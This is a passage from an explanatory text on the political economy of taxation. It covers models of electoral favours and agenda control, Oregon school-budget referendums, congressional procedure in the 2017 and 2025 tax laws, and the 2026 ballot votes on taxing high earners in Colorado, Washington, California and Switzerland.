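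Favours can also defeat redistribution altogether. Suppose one party proposes the median voter's flat tax of one third. Its rival proposes no income tax, but collects 20 thousand from everyone and spends the money on favours that vary at random between 0 and 40 thousand within each group. Voters have no party loyalties and know what they would get before they vote. A member of the poorest group would have 30 thousand under the flat tax, so she votes for the rival only if her favour is worth more than that. The rival wins 25% of the poorest group, 33%, 42% and 58% of the next three, and all of the richest. This gives it about 52% of the vote, although its plan would leave some of the poorest people with nothing.

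Bierbrauer and Boyer proved a general version of this result in *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* (2015; journal version 2016). If an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone and there are no party loyalties, one policy with favours gets at least half the votes against every welfare-maximising policy. It gets more than half unless the welfare-maximising policy also maximises total surplus.

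In the stable outcome, favours are spread evenly between zero and twice the average. When a rival distributes favours this way, offering a voter one more unit raises the chance of winning her vote by the same amount, whether she is rich or poor. All groups therefore have equal weight, and since money is worth the same to everyone, parties maximise total surplus. They set marginal tax rates of zero at every income, as in the flat-tax example with equal weights.

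Democracies do tax income at positive marginal rates, and Bierbrauer and Boyer call their result interesting only as a theoretical benchmark. A stable outcome may also not exist in their model. The result is still a serious objection to the idea that competition for votes naturally produces fair taxes, because it requires only the freedom to offer favours, not corruption or voter mistakes.

### Reading weights from actual taxes

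When Bierbrauer and Boyer add party loyalties, positive marginal rates become possible. If the elasticity of labour supply is a constant *e*, the marginal rate *T*′ that a party proposes for people with wage *w* satisfies:

*T*′/(1 − *T*′) = (1 + 1/*e*) × (1 − β) × (1 − *F*)/(*w* × *f*)

Here *F* is the share of people with lower wages, *f* is the density of people at this wage, and β measures how strongly the votes of people with this wage or more respond to a better offer, relative to the average voter. If *e* and the last fraction are both 0.5, the marginal rate is 43% when these people are half as responsive as average and 23% when they are 80% as responsive. If they are more responsive than average, the rate is negative, which means the government subsidises extra earnings.

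The formula for the tax that maximises social welfare has the same form, except that a relative welfare weight replaces β. Some researchers work backwards from actual tax rates to find the welfare weights that would justify them. But a low top rate could mean either that society cares a lot about high earners or that high earners readily switch parties, and the tax rate alone is not enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to any weights inferred from past policy and given to an AI tax designer. Bierbrauer and Boyer suggest calculating β from tax rates, wages and labour supply, then checking whether the values are plausible given how people in different income groups vote.

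## Agenda control in tax legislation

In many tax decisions, only one person or body, the agenda setter, can put a proposal to the vote, so no rival can answer it with a more popular one, as a competing party could. If the proposal fails, the policy that applies is called the reversion point. If the reversion point is bad enough, the setter in the five-household example can pass a tax almost twice as high as the median voter wants, with that voter's support.

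### A single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models an agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, who asks local residents to approve a budget. The superintendent wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. If they reject the budget, the law fixes what the district can spend. The median voter cannot get her favourite budget by rejecting the superintendent's, because nobody else can propose one.

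Let *V*ᵢ(*E*) be how much voter *i* likes spending level *E*, with a single peak, and let *Q* be spending at the reversion point. The setter proposes:

the largest *E* for which *V*ᵢ(*E*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*Q*) for at least half of the voters

The same reasoning applies to a flat tax. With the simple loss formula used earlier, the household on 40 thousand ends up with 40 + 20*t* − 30*t*² thousand at a tax rate of *t*. This amount is highest at a rate of one third and falls equally fast on both sides, so the household is indifferent between a reversion rate *r* and a rate of 2/3 − *r*. The table shows the most extreme rates that two kinds of setter can obtain, assuming that indifferent households vote yes.

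| Reversion rate | Outcome if the setter wants high taxes | Outcome if the setter wants low taxes | Median household's final income, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 0% | 40.0 |
| 20% | 46.7% | 20% | 42.8 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 16.7% | 42.5 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 40.0 |

If the tax falls to zero when the proposal fails, a setter who wants high taxes can get a rate of two thirds. The two poorest households prefer that rate to zero, and the median household is no worse off. If the tax instead reverts to one third, no other rate can pass. In every row, the median household has the same income whether the proposal passes or fails, so the setter takes everything it could have gained from a better tax.

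Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that voters can be better off if the agenda setter may impose some tax without their approval. For example, if the law guarantees the setter a rate of 20%, the highest rate the setter can get falls from 66.7% to 46.7%, and every household except the poorest has more income.

They also showed that the voter the setter must satisfy is not always the one whose preferred budget is the median. Each person's vote depends on the highest budget they will accept, and someone who prefers a modest budget may accept a large one if the alternative is terrible. In their example, a vote to replace an old bridge, the decisive voter changes with the bridge's condition.

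### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon held many votes of this kind. School districts could spend up to a legal limit without asking voters. Romer and Rosenthal explained that this limit came from a tax base that was linked to 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. Superintendents could not change it, and in many districts it was zero. Even in 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week (1989).

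Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed a reversion of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those just above it, after allowing for income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of students per family, as one would expect if the threat of closure made voters accept more spending. Some districts did close their schools for months after voters rejected their budgets.

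Voters also seemed to underestimate the funding their district would have if a proposal failed. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, but Ladha and colleagues found that people voted as if this money did not exist. If they had known about it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, later modelled a setter who alone knows the reversion point, meaning what happens if the proposal fails. Voters can then learn something about the reversion point from the proposal.

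Other results fit the simple model less well. With perfect information, a superintendent would propose a budget that only just passed, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote, and the typical first vote was about 53.5% in favour. Superintendents could hold further votes, but they rarely made large concessions. Of the 42 districts that lost, 16 proposed the same budget again and three proposed a slightly larger one. Above the $211 threshold, a 10% higher reversion was associated with proposals about 2% higher, although the perfect-information model predicts lower ones. Romer and Rosenthal had shown that this prediction becomes ambiguous when the setter does not know who will turn out. The Oregon data therefore support the effect of a closure threat better than they support the exact relationship in the table.

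Another test came in 1987, when the legislature, after a series of school closures, created a "safety net" that let districts keep the previous year's tax rate if voters rejected an increase. Education Week (1988) reported that officials expected as many as 54 districts to rely on it that year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. Voters could now reject an increase without closing the schools, but districts could still lose services. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* describes a district that lost its school buses for rural students, its band and all its sports after voters defeated a levy.

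A setter's power appears to vary with the size of the district. In a study of 544 New York school districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* likewise reports that large Oregon districts used low reversions and implicit threats of closure to obtain more than voters wanted between 1981 and 1986. One possible reason is that residents of a small district can more easily complain to the school board or replace it.

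A veto is still better for voters than no vote if the government wants to spend more than they do. Feld and Matsusaka estimated in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* that mandatory referendums on new programmes reduced spending by 19% in the median Swiss canton.

### Several proposals in a row

A setter who can make several proposals may be even more powerful. McKelvey's theorem, that a series of votes can lead to almost any policy, assumes that voters do not look ahead, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) showed that foresight may not protect them. In its model, the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. If policies can be varied in enough ways, she gets her favourite outcome even though voters foresee her choices.

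The example of dividing 100 shows how this can happen. Suppose a poor, a middle-income and a rich person start with (40, 60, 0). The rich person can make two proposals, and people vote yes when indifferent. If the first proposal fails, the rich person will propose (40, 0, 60), which the poor person will accept. The middle-income person foresees that she would then get nothing, so she accepts a first proposal of (0, 0, 100).

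Congress's procedures may give an agenda setter more influence than older theories assumed. Those theories mostly covered agendas on which members vote on amendments in a standard order. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that Congress often uses other kinds of agendas, and that these increase the setter's influence even when members vote strategically.

Choosing the order of votes gives the setter less power if one tax beats every other. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the winning mix of flat taxes had enough support to win even if more than a simple majority were required. But even a tax that beats every alternative cannot win if the setter refuses to put it to a vote.

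### Stability that comes from the rules

The same restrictions that give setters power can prevent majority cycles. In 1979, Shepsle studied legislatures that divide their members into committees, give each committee its own subjects, and limit the amendments that other members can make. He used the term structure-induced equilibrium for a policy that is stable because of these rules but might lose to some alternative in an unrestricted vote.

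Suppose three legislators must set a lower and an upper tax rate, and each prefers pairs of rates closer to her favourite.

| Legislator | Favourite lower rate | Favourite upper rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 30% |
| Eli | 20% | 60% |
| Fay | 30% | 40% |

If Dana, Eli and Fay must vote on one rate at a time, they settle on the median preference for each, 20% and 40%. Dana and Eli block any increase in the lower rate, and Eli and Fay block any cut. Majorities also block any change to the upper rate. But if someone can propose both rates together, Dana and Eli will vote for 14% and 42%. Dana gets a large cut in the lower rate, Eli gets a small increase in the upper rate, and both prefer the package to 20% and 40%. When any pair of rates can be proposed, no pair can beat every other.

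On this view, tax laws are stable because the rules prevent many deals between legislators, not because of the deals themselves.

William Riker replied in 1980 that legislators choose the rules too. If Dana and Eli see that the ban on packages keeps them from getting a better tax, they can vote to lift it. The fight then moves from the tax to procedure, where the instability may return. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* treats this as the most important criticism of structure-induced equilibrium.

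Riker's point is correct, but rules may still last longer than the policies they protect. Once the ban on packages is lifted, Fay could offer Dana rates of 18% and 33%, which both prefer to 14% and 42%. Eli would then be worse off than before he helped to lift the ban. If he foresees this, he will vote to keep it. A rule that legislators could change may therefore survive because enough of them fear what would follow. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016) discusses a similar answer to Riker, in which the rules are part of a wider equilibrium that people have no reason to leave.

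### How Congress votes on taxes

The US Constitution requires bills to raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives, where the Committee on Ways and Means writes them. The committee's right to propose a tax does not give it full control, because other members may be able to amend its bill or use a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill it is holding back. Shepsle and Weingast therefore argued in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that the power to propose and to block is not enough to explain committees' influence.

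A closed rule removes most of these options by barring members from offering amendments on the House floor, so they face something close to Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it vote. The House must approve the rule by majority vote before it debates the bill. Members who dislike the restriction can vote it down, as Riker's argument suggests, but they usually have to defy their party's leaders to do so.

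The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, which gives the minority party a veto over most tax bills. Budget reconciliation is a procedure that limits debate and lets a simple majority pass tax and spending changes. Senators can still propose many amendments, so the majority's leaders have less control than they would under a closed rule. Reconciliation also restricts what a bill can contain. In particular, senators can object to provisions that would increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers.

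In *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress*, Krehbiel defended Shepsle's theory as useful for understanding Congress despite its simplifications. The theory usually treats the reversion point as given, a simplification that is especially important for taxes because Congress can write an expiry date into a tax law and so decide what will happen years later if nobody can agree.

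### The expiring tax cuts of 2017

Republicans used reconciliation to pass large tax cuts in 2017. They made the corporate rate cut permanent but set most of the cuts for individuals to expire after 2025, partly to comply with reconciliation's limit on later deficits. If Congress did nothing by the end of 2025, most people's income taxes would rise.

Romer and Rosenthal had warned about this kind of arrangement in 1978, when Congress was considering "sunset" laws that would end programmes unless it renewed them. Supporters hoped to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal argued that an agency could gain power if its programme was due to end, because legislators would accept an inflated budget to save the useful parts. The expiring tax cuts gave whoever drafted a new tax bill a similar advantage. In the table, a setter who wants low taxes cannot pass a rate below one third when that is the reversion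 rate, but can pass 16.7% when the reversion rate is 50%.

In 2025, Republicans controlled both chambers and put the extension into a single bill with new tax cuts, lower spending on health care and food aid for poorer people, and a $5 trillion increase in the federal debt limit. The House considered its version under a closed rule. The Senate changed the bill and passed it by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House then accepted the Senate's text by 218 to 214.

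In August 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated how the act would affect households compared with letting the 2017 tax cuts expire. It found that the poorest tenth would lose about $1,200 a year on average, mainly because of the spending reductions, while households in the middle would gain roughly $800 to $1,200 and the richest tenth about $13,600. Much of the middle's gain came from avoiding a tax rise that the 2017 law had scheduled, so it would have been much smaller if measured against a continuation of the 2017 cuts.

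The fight was also over what to compare the bill with. Supporters urged members to pass it because taxes would otherwise rise, which treated expiry of the 2017 cuts as the reversion point. But when Senate Republicans applied the limit on later deficits, they measured costs as if the cuts would continue anyway, which allowed them to make the extension permanent. This illustrates Riker's claim that people who care about an outcome will fight over the rules that produce it.

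The leaders' power as agenda setters was limited. They could lose only three Republican votes in the Senate, and they made concessions to their own members. For example, House Republicans from high-tax states secured a larger federal deduction for state and local taxes. One would expect close votes if a setter moved a bill as near to its own preferences as could still pass, but the close votes could also reflect the party's narrow majorities.

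### How much voters decide

In the flat-tax model, a successful proposal gives limited information about what the decisive voter wants. If she accepts a rate of 60% when the reversion is zero, her favourite rate is at least 30%, the midpoint between the two. An observer who assumed that 60% was her favourite could overstate it by a factor of two.

The uncertainty is greatest when the reversion point is far from what voters want. A setter who can choose when to hold the vote can wait until then. If Congress had extended the expiring cuts in a separate bill, it could have voted on the new cuts and the spending reductions without a general tax rise pending. Those measures might still have passed, but their supporters could not have used the threat of a tax rise.

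Passage of the 2025 act shows that a majority of legislators preferred it to what they expected if it failed, but not that they or the public preferred it to an extension limited to people below a certain income. Voters had more influence over the act's general direction, because Donald Trump had campaigned on extending the tax cuts and voters then gave his party control of the agenda. They had much less say over which other measures Congress attached to the extension, since the 2024 election let them choose between parties but not between versions of the bill.

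## Ballot votes on progressive taxes in US states and Switzerland

In some American states and in Switzerland, citizens vote directly on tax laws. These votes test the median-voter model more cleanly than elections do, because people choose between a proposed tax and the existing law rather than between parties with positions on dozens of issues. With only two options, a majority cycle cannot arise. Analysts can also count how many taxpayers would pay more and how many would pay less. If people cared only about their own tax bills, the share who voted yes would be close to the share whose bills would fall.

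### Colorado's six tax rates

In November 2026, Colorado voted on Amendment 87, which replaced a flat income tax of 4.4% with six rates. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Initiative 195* (2026), an official analysis of the same schedule, the rates are 3.7% on the first $25,000 of taxable income, 4.2% up to $100,000, 4.4% up to $500,000, 7.4% up to $750,000, 7.9% up to $1 million and 8.4% above that. They apply to people and corporations. The table shows the effect in dollars a year at six levels of taxable income.

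| Taxable income | Tax at flat 4.4% | Tax under Amendment 87 | Change | New average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 880 | 740 | −140 | 3.70% |
| 75,000 | 3,300 | 3,025 | −275 | 4.03% |
| 300,000 | 13,200 | 12,875 | −325 | 4.29% |
| 550,000 | 24,200 | 25,375 | +1,175 | 4.61% |
| 1,000,000 | 44,000 | 59,925 | +15,925 | 5.99% |
| 10,000,000 | 440,000 | 815,925 | +375,925 | 8.16% |

Everyone with a taxable income between $100,000 and $500,000 saves $325, the largest possible saving. Above $500,000 the rate is 3 points higher than before, so another $10,833 of income cancels the saving. The break-even income is therefore about $511,000, which matches the official figure that Marsden (2026) reported in *5 states vote for major changes to income tax*. The reform is not quite monotonic, because the poorest taxpayers save less than those in the middle, but a single break-even income still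 separates winners from losers.

Very few people are above that income. Using a slightly higher cut-off of $550,000, CBS News' *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87 which changes how income taxes are calculated* put the losers at 3% of individual taxpayers and 5% of businesses. Yet only 51.7% of voters supported the amendment, according to Gonzales's *Proposition NN and Amendment 87 reverse years of K-12 funding failure*, written the week after the election.

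Suppose the losers made up 3% of voters, the same as their share of taxpayers, and all voted no. The other 45 points of the no vote must then have come from people whose taxes would fall, so about 47% of them voted against their own tax cut. If the losers were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, the figure would still be 45%.

### Why people might reject a tax cut

A self-interested voter also has to consider what the tax does to public services and to the economy. She should vote yes if:

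tax saving + value to her of extra services > harm she expects from the tax

Legislative staff expected Amendment 87 to raise about $2 billion in 2027–28. Some news reports gave $2.7 billion, which is the maximum after allowing for errors in the forecast. Colorado had 4.1 million active registered voters, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026), so the new revenue is about $480 per voter. A voter with a taxable income of $75,000 would get a $275 tax cut. If she also expects to get her full share of the new revenue in useful services, her total gain is about $755, or 1% of her taxable income. If she expects the state to waste the money, she gains only the tax cut, which is less than 0.4% of her taxable income.

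Business groups said the tax would raise prices, reduce hiring and drive companies out of Colorado. A voter who expected this to cost her 1% of her income had a selfish reason to reject the amendment, so even fairly mild pessimism was enough for a no vote. The large no vote among people whose taxes would fall therefore does not show that they were generous to the rich or misunderstood the proposal, though some may have been confused. According to HPPR's *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87, imposing higher income taxes on top earners*, opponents ran inaccurate advertisements claiming that the amendment would raise taxes on Social Security and veterans' benefits. But a chart on the ballot showed that most taxpayers would save money.

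Some people liked only part of the proposal. One voter told a reporter that he wanted higher taxes on corporations but not on people, and voted no because the amendment combined them. Governor Jared Polis, by contrast, accepted the new rates for individuals but warned in an interview that higher rates for businesses would cause mass unemployment, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Group behind Colorado graduated income tax ballot measure claims victory* (2026). A version limited to individuals might have been more popular, but the campaign groups that wrote the amendment, like any agenda setter, chose which version to put to voters.

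### The failures of 2013 and 2018

Woodruff notes in *Supporters of Colorado's graduated income tax measure celebrate victory* that Colorado voters had already rejected graduated income taxes twice. In 2013, Amendment 66 would have replaced a flat rate of 4.63% with 5% on the first $75,000 and 5.9% above that, so everyone who paid income tax would have paid more. Nearly two thirds of voters rejected it. In 2018, Amendment 73 would have kept the existing rate on income up to $150,000 and raised it above that, to as much as 8.25%. About 46% of voters supported it.

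Support therefore rose from about 35% when everyone would have paid more, to 46% when most people's income tax would have stayed the same, and to 52% when almost everyone would pay less, as expected if voters cared about their own tax bills. But the increase from 2018 to 2026 is small for a change that offered nearly every taxpayer a cut, and other things had changed. Analysts whom Gonzales interviewed pointed to a strong election for Democrats, anger about inequality and several years of state budget cuts.

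The 2018 proposal also needed 55% of the vote because it added text to the state constitution. Amendment 87 only removed text and its tax brackets went into ordinary law, so it needed a simple majority and would have failed under a 55% requirement.

Conservatives put a rival measure, Proposition 136, on the same ballot. It would have capped the income tax rate at 4.4%, leaving current taxes unchanged but blocking the higher brackets. Chalkbeat's *Colorado Amendment 87 would make big changes to Colorado's tax system* (2026) reported that, according to the state's ballot guide, the legislature or a court would have to resolve the conflict if both measures passed. Before the vote, CBS News' *Amendment 87 will have a far-reaching impact on Colorado taxpayers* (2026) described one possibility, that the lower rates would take effect while the cap blocked the higher ones. This would have given Colorado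 a tax cut with no new revenue, which neither side had proposed.

Voters rejected Proposition 136, with 52.4% against it in a partial count reported in Denver7's *Amendment 87 supporters declare victory on Colorado's graduated income tax measure* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of the result for Amendment 87, which suggests that most voters understood that the two measures conflicted.

After the election, the conservative group Advance Colorado sued to stop the state from collecting the new tax. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit claims Amendment 87 could raise taxes for thousands of Colorado taxpayers*, the group alleges that analysts misjudged the effect on people who earn part of their income outside the state. It says about 55,000 taxpayers with incomes between $500,000 and $1 million would pay around $2,600 more on average, instead of saving $284 as the ballot guide stated. No court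 has ruled on this. Even if the group is right, well over 90% of taxpayers would still pay less, since 55,000 is little more than 1% of the number of registered voters. The group also claims that the amendment broke a rule requiring tax increases to appear on the ballot as separate questions.

### Washington's vote to keep a tax on millionaires

Voters in Washington state faced a similar choice on the same day, but there the tax was already law. In March 2026, the legislature had passed a 9.9% tax on annual income above $1 million, to take effect in 2028. Someone with an income of $1.5 million would pay $49,500, or 3.3% of that income, while someone with $10 million would pay 8.9%. Initiative 645 would have repealed the tax and banned future state and local taxes on personal income. Voters rejected it by 58% to 42%, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *California nixed a billionaire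 tax*.

The result was a large change for Washington. Its voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the previous century, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026). They approved an income tax in 1932, but the state supreme court struck it down. In 2010, about 64% voted against a tax on income above $200,000 for individuals and $400,000 for couples.

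The threshold in 2026 was much higher, but voters were also deciding whether to repeal the tax rather than whether to introduce it. People who were unsure and preferred to leave the law unchanged would vote against the tax in 2010 but against its repeal in 2026. Some of the change between the two results may therefore reflect caution about changing the law rather than greater support for taxing high incomes.

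The ballot also carried a warning, drafted by the attorney general's office, that repeal would mean cuts to services such as education and health care. A Seattle pollster told the Los Angeles Times that people were significantly more likely to support the tax after seeing the warning. Supporters of repeal argued that it could mislead voters, because the state was not due to collect any revenue from the tax until 2029. A lawsuit over whether the state constitution allows the tax is still in progress.

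### California's votes on income and wealth

California voters treated taxes on high incomes very differently from taxes on large fortunes. They approved Proposition 3 by a wide margin, making permanent the higher income tax rates on roughly the top 2% of taxpayers. These rates start at about $371,000 for a single person and would otherwise have expired around the end of 2030. Marsden reports an official estimate that they raise $5 billion to $15 billion a year.

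On the same ballot, voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. Reports of the result differ because California counts votes slowly. *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026) put the no vote at 55.6% with about 60% of votes counted. Later reports gave 53% (Los Angeles Times) and 52% (Associated Press, published by WFTV).

Billionaires also funded Propositions 41 and 42, which were designed to cancel the billionaire tax in Proposition 40. If either had passed with more votes than Proposition 40, it could have stopped the tax from taking effect, even if a majority had voted for the tax.

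California voters rejected Proposition 41 but narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on personal property, including financial assets but not real estate. Proposition 42 led by 2.6 percentage points with about 96% of votes counted, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. State legislators cannot override the ban, but voters can repeal it, and the union behind Proposition 40 has talked of trying again in 2028.

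Before Proposition 40 qualified for the ballot, the union offered to lower the rate from 5% to 2% in return for Governor Gavin Newsom's support. The governor's office said the tax would still be flawed, and the talks failed. A lower rate might have won over the few extra voters the tax needed, but this is hard to know because many objections applied to any state tax on wealth.

### Explaining the different results

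The table compares the four votes on taxing the rich.

| Vote | Who would pay | Support for the tax | Side with more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 3 | Top 2% of taxpayers | Large majority | No well-funded opposition |
| Washington, Initiative 645 | Incomes above $1 million | 58% | Supporters |
| Colorado, Amendment 87 | About 3% of individuals, and larger businesses | 52% | Opponents |
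| California, Proposition 40 | Billionaires | 47–48% | Opponents |

Support for the four taxes did not rise as the number of people taxed fell. Proposition 40 would have taxed by far the fewest people, and it was the only one voters rejected.

Differences in campaign funding fit the results better. Opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters by ten to one. More than $500 million went towards defeating the tax and passing the two countermeasures, according to *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The countermeasures forced the union to spend most of its funds on gathering signatures, leaving it little money to respond to opponents' advertisements. In Washington, supporters of the tax raised more than three times as much as the campaign for repeal.

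But Amendment 87 passed even though its main supporting committee raised about $2.7 million and two of the opposing committees raised about $7 million between them. The Illinois vote in 2020 is another reason to doubt that money decides these votes. Governor J. B. Pritzker spent more than $50 million of his own money to support an amendment allowing graduated income tax rates. The billionaire Ken Griffin spent about as much against it, and about 53% of voters rejected it. Donors may also give more when they expect a close vote or have a lot to lose, so heavy spending and a close result can go together without one causing the other.

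Democratic leaders also took different sides. Washington's Democratic governor and the state's major unions supported the tax. In California, the state Democratic Party supported Proposition 40, but Newsom, his elected successor and the teachers' union opposed it. A Sacramento political strategist who took no part in the campaign told the Los Angeles Times that their opposition gave moderate voters permission to vote no. In Colorado, most Democratic officials supported Amendment 87, but the governor and the governor-elect both opposed it, according to *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul* (Alvarez, 2026). Voter support was thus highest where the party was most united, although Illinois again fits poorly because its Democratic governor led the campaign for the amendment. Money and party support also went together in these votes, and four results are too few to separate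 their effects.

The Democratic wave probably mattered too, and it could have helped Colorado's Amendment 87 mainly by changing how people registered with neither party voted. They cast nearly half the ballots, and if 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported the amendment, it needed about half of their votes to pass. The turnout gap between the parties was too small to decide the result. In Colorado, 76.9% of registered Democrats and 72.7% of registered Republicans returned ballots. If Republicans had matched the Democratic rate, about 38,000 more of them would have voted. The amendment was ahead by roughly 90,000 votes, so it would have passed even if they had all voted no.

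### Fear of departures and lower thresholds

Opponents in all three states warned that rich people would leave and take their tax payments with them. A Stanford University study reported by CBS News found that billionaires who had already left California had removed about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, from possible taxation. The study concluded that Proposition 40 might raise only $30 billion, compared with the $100 billion the proposition's supporters expected.

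The departures explain only part of this gap. If $540 billion was 30% of the total, the total was $1.8 trillion, and a 5% tax on it would have raised $90 billion, or $63 billion without the people who left. The rest of the gap must come from other assumptions, such as which assets the state could tax and how it would value them.

Voters also had to consider the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. Economists who supported Proposition 40, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, wrote that billionaires' state income tax between 2019 and 2025 came to 1.6% of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth. That is about $22 billion. Even the Stanford estimate of revenue from the one-time tax, $30 billion, is higher, so the loss of billionaires' own income tax would take years to cancel it out. The calculation leaves out taxes from employees and companies that might leave with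 them, and from future billionaires who might settle elsewhere. The fear of departures was reasonable, but the opponents' claim that the tax would leave a "permanent hole" in the budget depends heavily on these less certain effects.

Washington had also lost some very rich residents, including Jeff Bezos, but its voters kept their tax, possibly because the state had no income tax revenue to lose when they left.

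Another fear is that a tax on the rich will later reach ordinary people. In Washington, supporters of repeal said the legislature could lower the $1 million threshold. KNKX's *Latest results for the 3 initiatives on every Washington voter's ballot* reports that at least one Democrat had shown interest in taxing incomes from $250,000. It also reports that the governor promised to veto any bill lowering the threshold, though that promise would not bind later governors.

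The rules in other states gave voters different degrees of protection. Illinois's amendment would have let legislators change the graduated rates without asking voters again, and opponents warned that they would raise taxes on the middle class next. Massachusetts voters, by contrast, wrote a 4% surtax on income above $1 million into their constitution in 2022, with a threshold that rises with inflation. About 52% approved it. In Colorado, legislators still need voters' approval to raise taxes. These three results fit the idea that people are more willing to tax the rich if they keep control over who counts as rich. But of the three states that approved such a tax, Washington gave voters the weakest protection and had the highest support.

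Earmarking revenue for popular services probably helps a tax pass, since it gives people something to gain besides a small tax cut. Earmarking cannot explain why Proposition 40 failed when the others passed, because supporters of all four taxes promised money for education, health care or both. Earmarks may also persuade only people who trust the government to honor them. One Colorado voter who supported Amendment 87 said his only reservation was whether officials would spend the money as promised.

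Proposition 40 was the only one of the four that taxed assets. The same voters decided Propositions 3 and 40 on the same day, so differences in the electorate cannot explain the different results. This is fairly good evidence that Californians were more comfortable with taxing high incomes than large fortunes. But Proposition 3 kept an existing tax and had no serious opposition, so a dislike of taxing assets cannot explain the whole difference. Opponents of Proposition 40 also claimed that it was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts, so some voters may have objected to the wealth tax mainly because they feared its threshold would fall.

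These were only some of the year's votes on tax measures. On the same day, North Carolina voters lowered the constitutional limit on their income tax rate, and Iowa voters made future increases harder to pass.

### Swiss votes on taxing the rich

Swiss citizens can propose a change to the federal constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures. The change passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the 26 states that make up the country. Opponents of redistribution might have expected this system to produce heavy taxes on the rich, but voters have repeatedly rejected them:

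| Year | Proposal | Share voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A 20% federal tax on inheritances above 2 million francs | 71% |
| 2021 | Heavier taxes on investment income above a threshold | 65% |
| 2025 | A 50% federal tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs | 78% |

The 2025 proposal would have applied to far fewer people than the one in 2015 but received less support. As in California, taxing fewer people did not make a tax more popular. But the 2025 rate was much higher, and owners of large family companies warned that they would leave the country or that their heirs might have to sell the business. The Young Socialists, who proposed the tax, also wanted to spend the money on climate policy, which may have put off people who would have supported a tax that funded something else.

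O'Sullivan (2025), in *Why calls to 'tax the rich' are loud, popular*, contrasts such defeats with opinion polls that often find large majorities in favour of taxing the wealthiest. People who support the general idea, which is what polls usually ask about, can still reject a ballot measure over its particular rate, threshold or use of the money, and opponents have months to find fault with these details.

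Concern about people leaving seems to explain the Swiss results better than a general dislike of taxing assets, because every canton already has an annual wealth tax. Cantons also compete for rich residents, and the public is used to the argument that higher taxes drive them away.

Obwalden, a small canton in central Switzerland, took that competition unusually far. In December 2005, about 86% of its voters approved an income tax whose average rate fell for people with very high incomes. Most voters were not rich, so the median-voter model of a flat tax can hardly explain this result, but it makes more sense if the lower rate brings in new taxpayers.

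Suppose the five households have a flat tax of 30%, which raises 90 thousand and funds a transfer of 18 thousand to each of them. They then cut the rate on income above 100 thousand to 10%. The richest household, with an income of 150 thousand, pays 10 thousand less. But if the lower rate attracts a household with an income of 600 thousand, the newcomer pays 80 thousand. Revenue rises to 160 thousand, and each of the six households receives 26.7 thousand. All five original households are better off, although, before transfers, the newcomer pays 13% of its income in tax and the household with 150 thousand pays 23%.

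When a rich taxpayer moves to Obwalden, the place they left loses revenue, but its residents cannot vote on Obwalden's taxes. If other places cut their rates in response, Obwalden loses its advantage, and the rich may pay less everywhere without moving. A majority in each canton can therefore support a tax cut for the rich that would make most people in the country worse off if every canton copied it.

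A very large majority of voters in Obwalden supported a regressive tax, but Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court annulled it in 2007 because it violated the constitutional principle that people should pay tax according to their economic capacity. Obwalden's voters then approved a single rate with a tax-free allowance.

### Direct democracy and redistribution in the cantons

Swiss cantons differ in how much direct control they give citizens over laws and spending, so researchers can study whether this control affects redistribution. In *The Effect of Direct Democracy on Income Redistribution* (2010), Feld, Fischer and Kirchgässner compared cantons using tax data from 1981 to 1997 and a 1992 survey of individuals. Cantons with stronger direct democracy spent less on welfare and collected less from taxes on income and property. But they did not reduce inequality by less once the researchers accounted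 for the initial distribution of income.

Feld and his co-authors suggest that these cantons may redistribute more efficiently. Voters who must approve new programmes might reject some that only return money to the households that paid it in tax, but keep those that help people with low incomes. The earlier finding that mandatory referendums reduced spending in Swiss cantons is consistent with this, but neither result shows which programmes voters would have cut.

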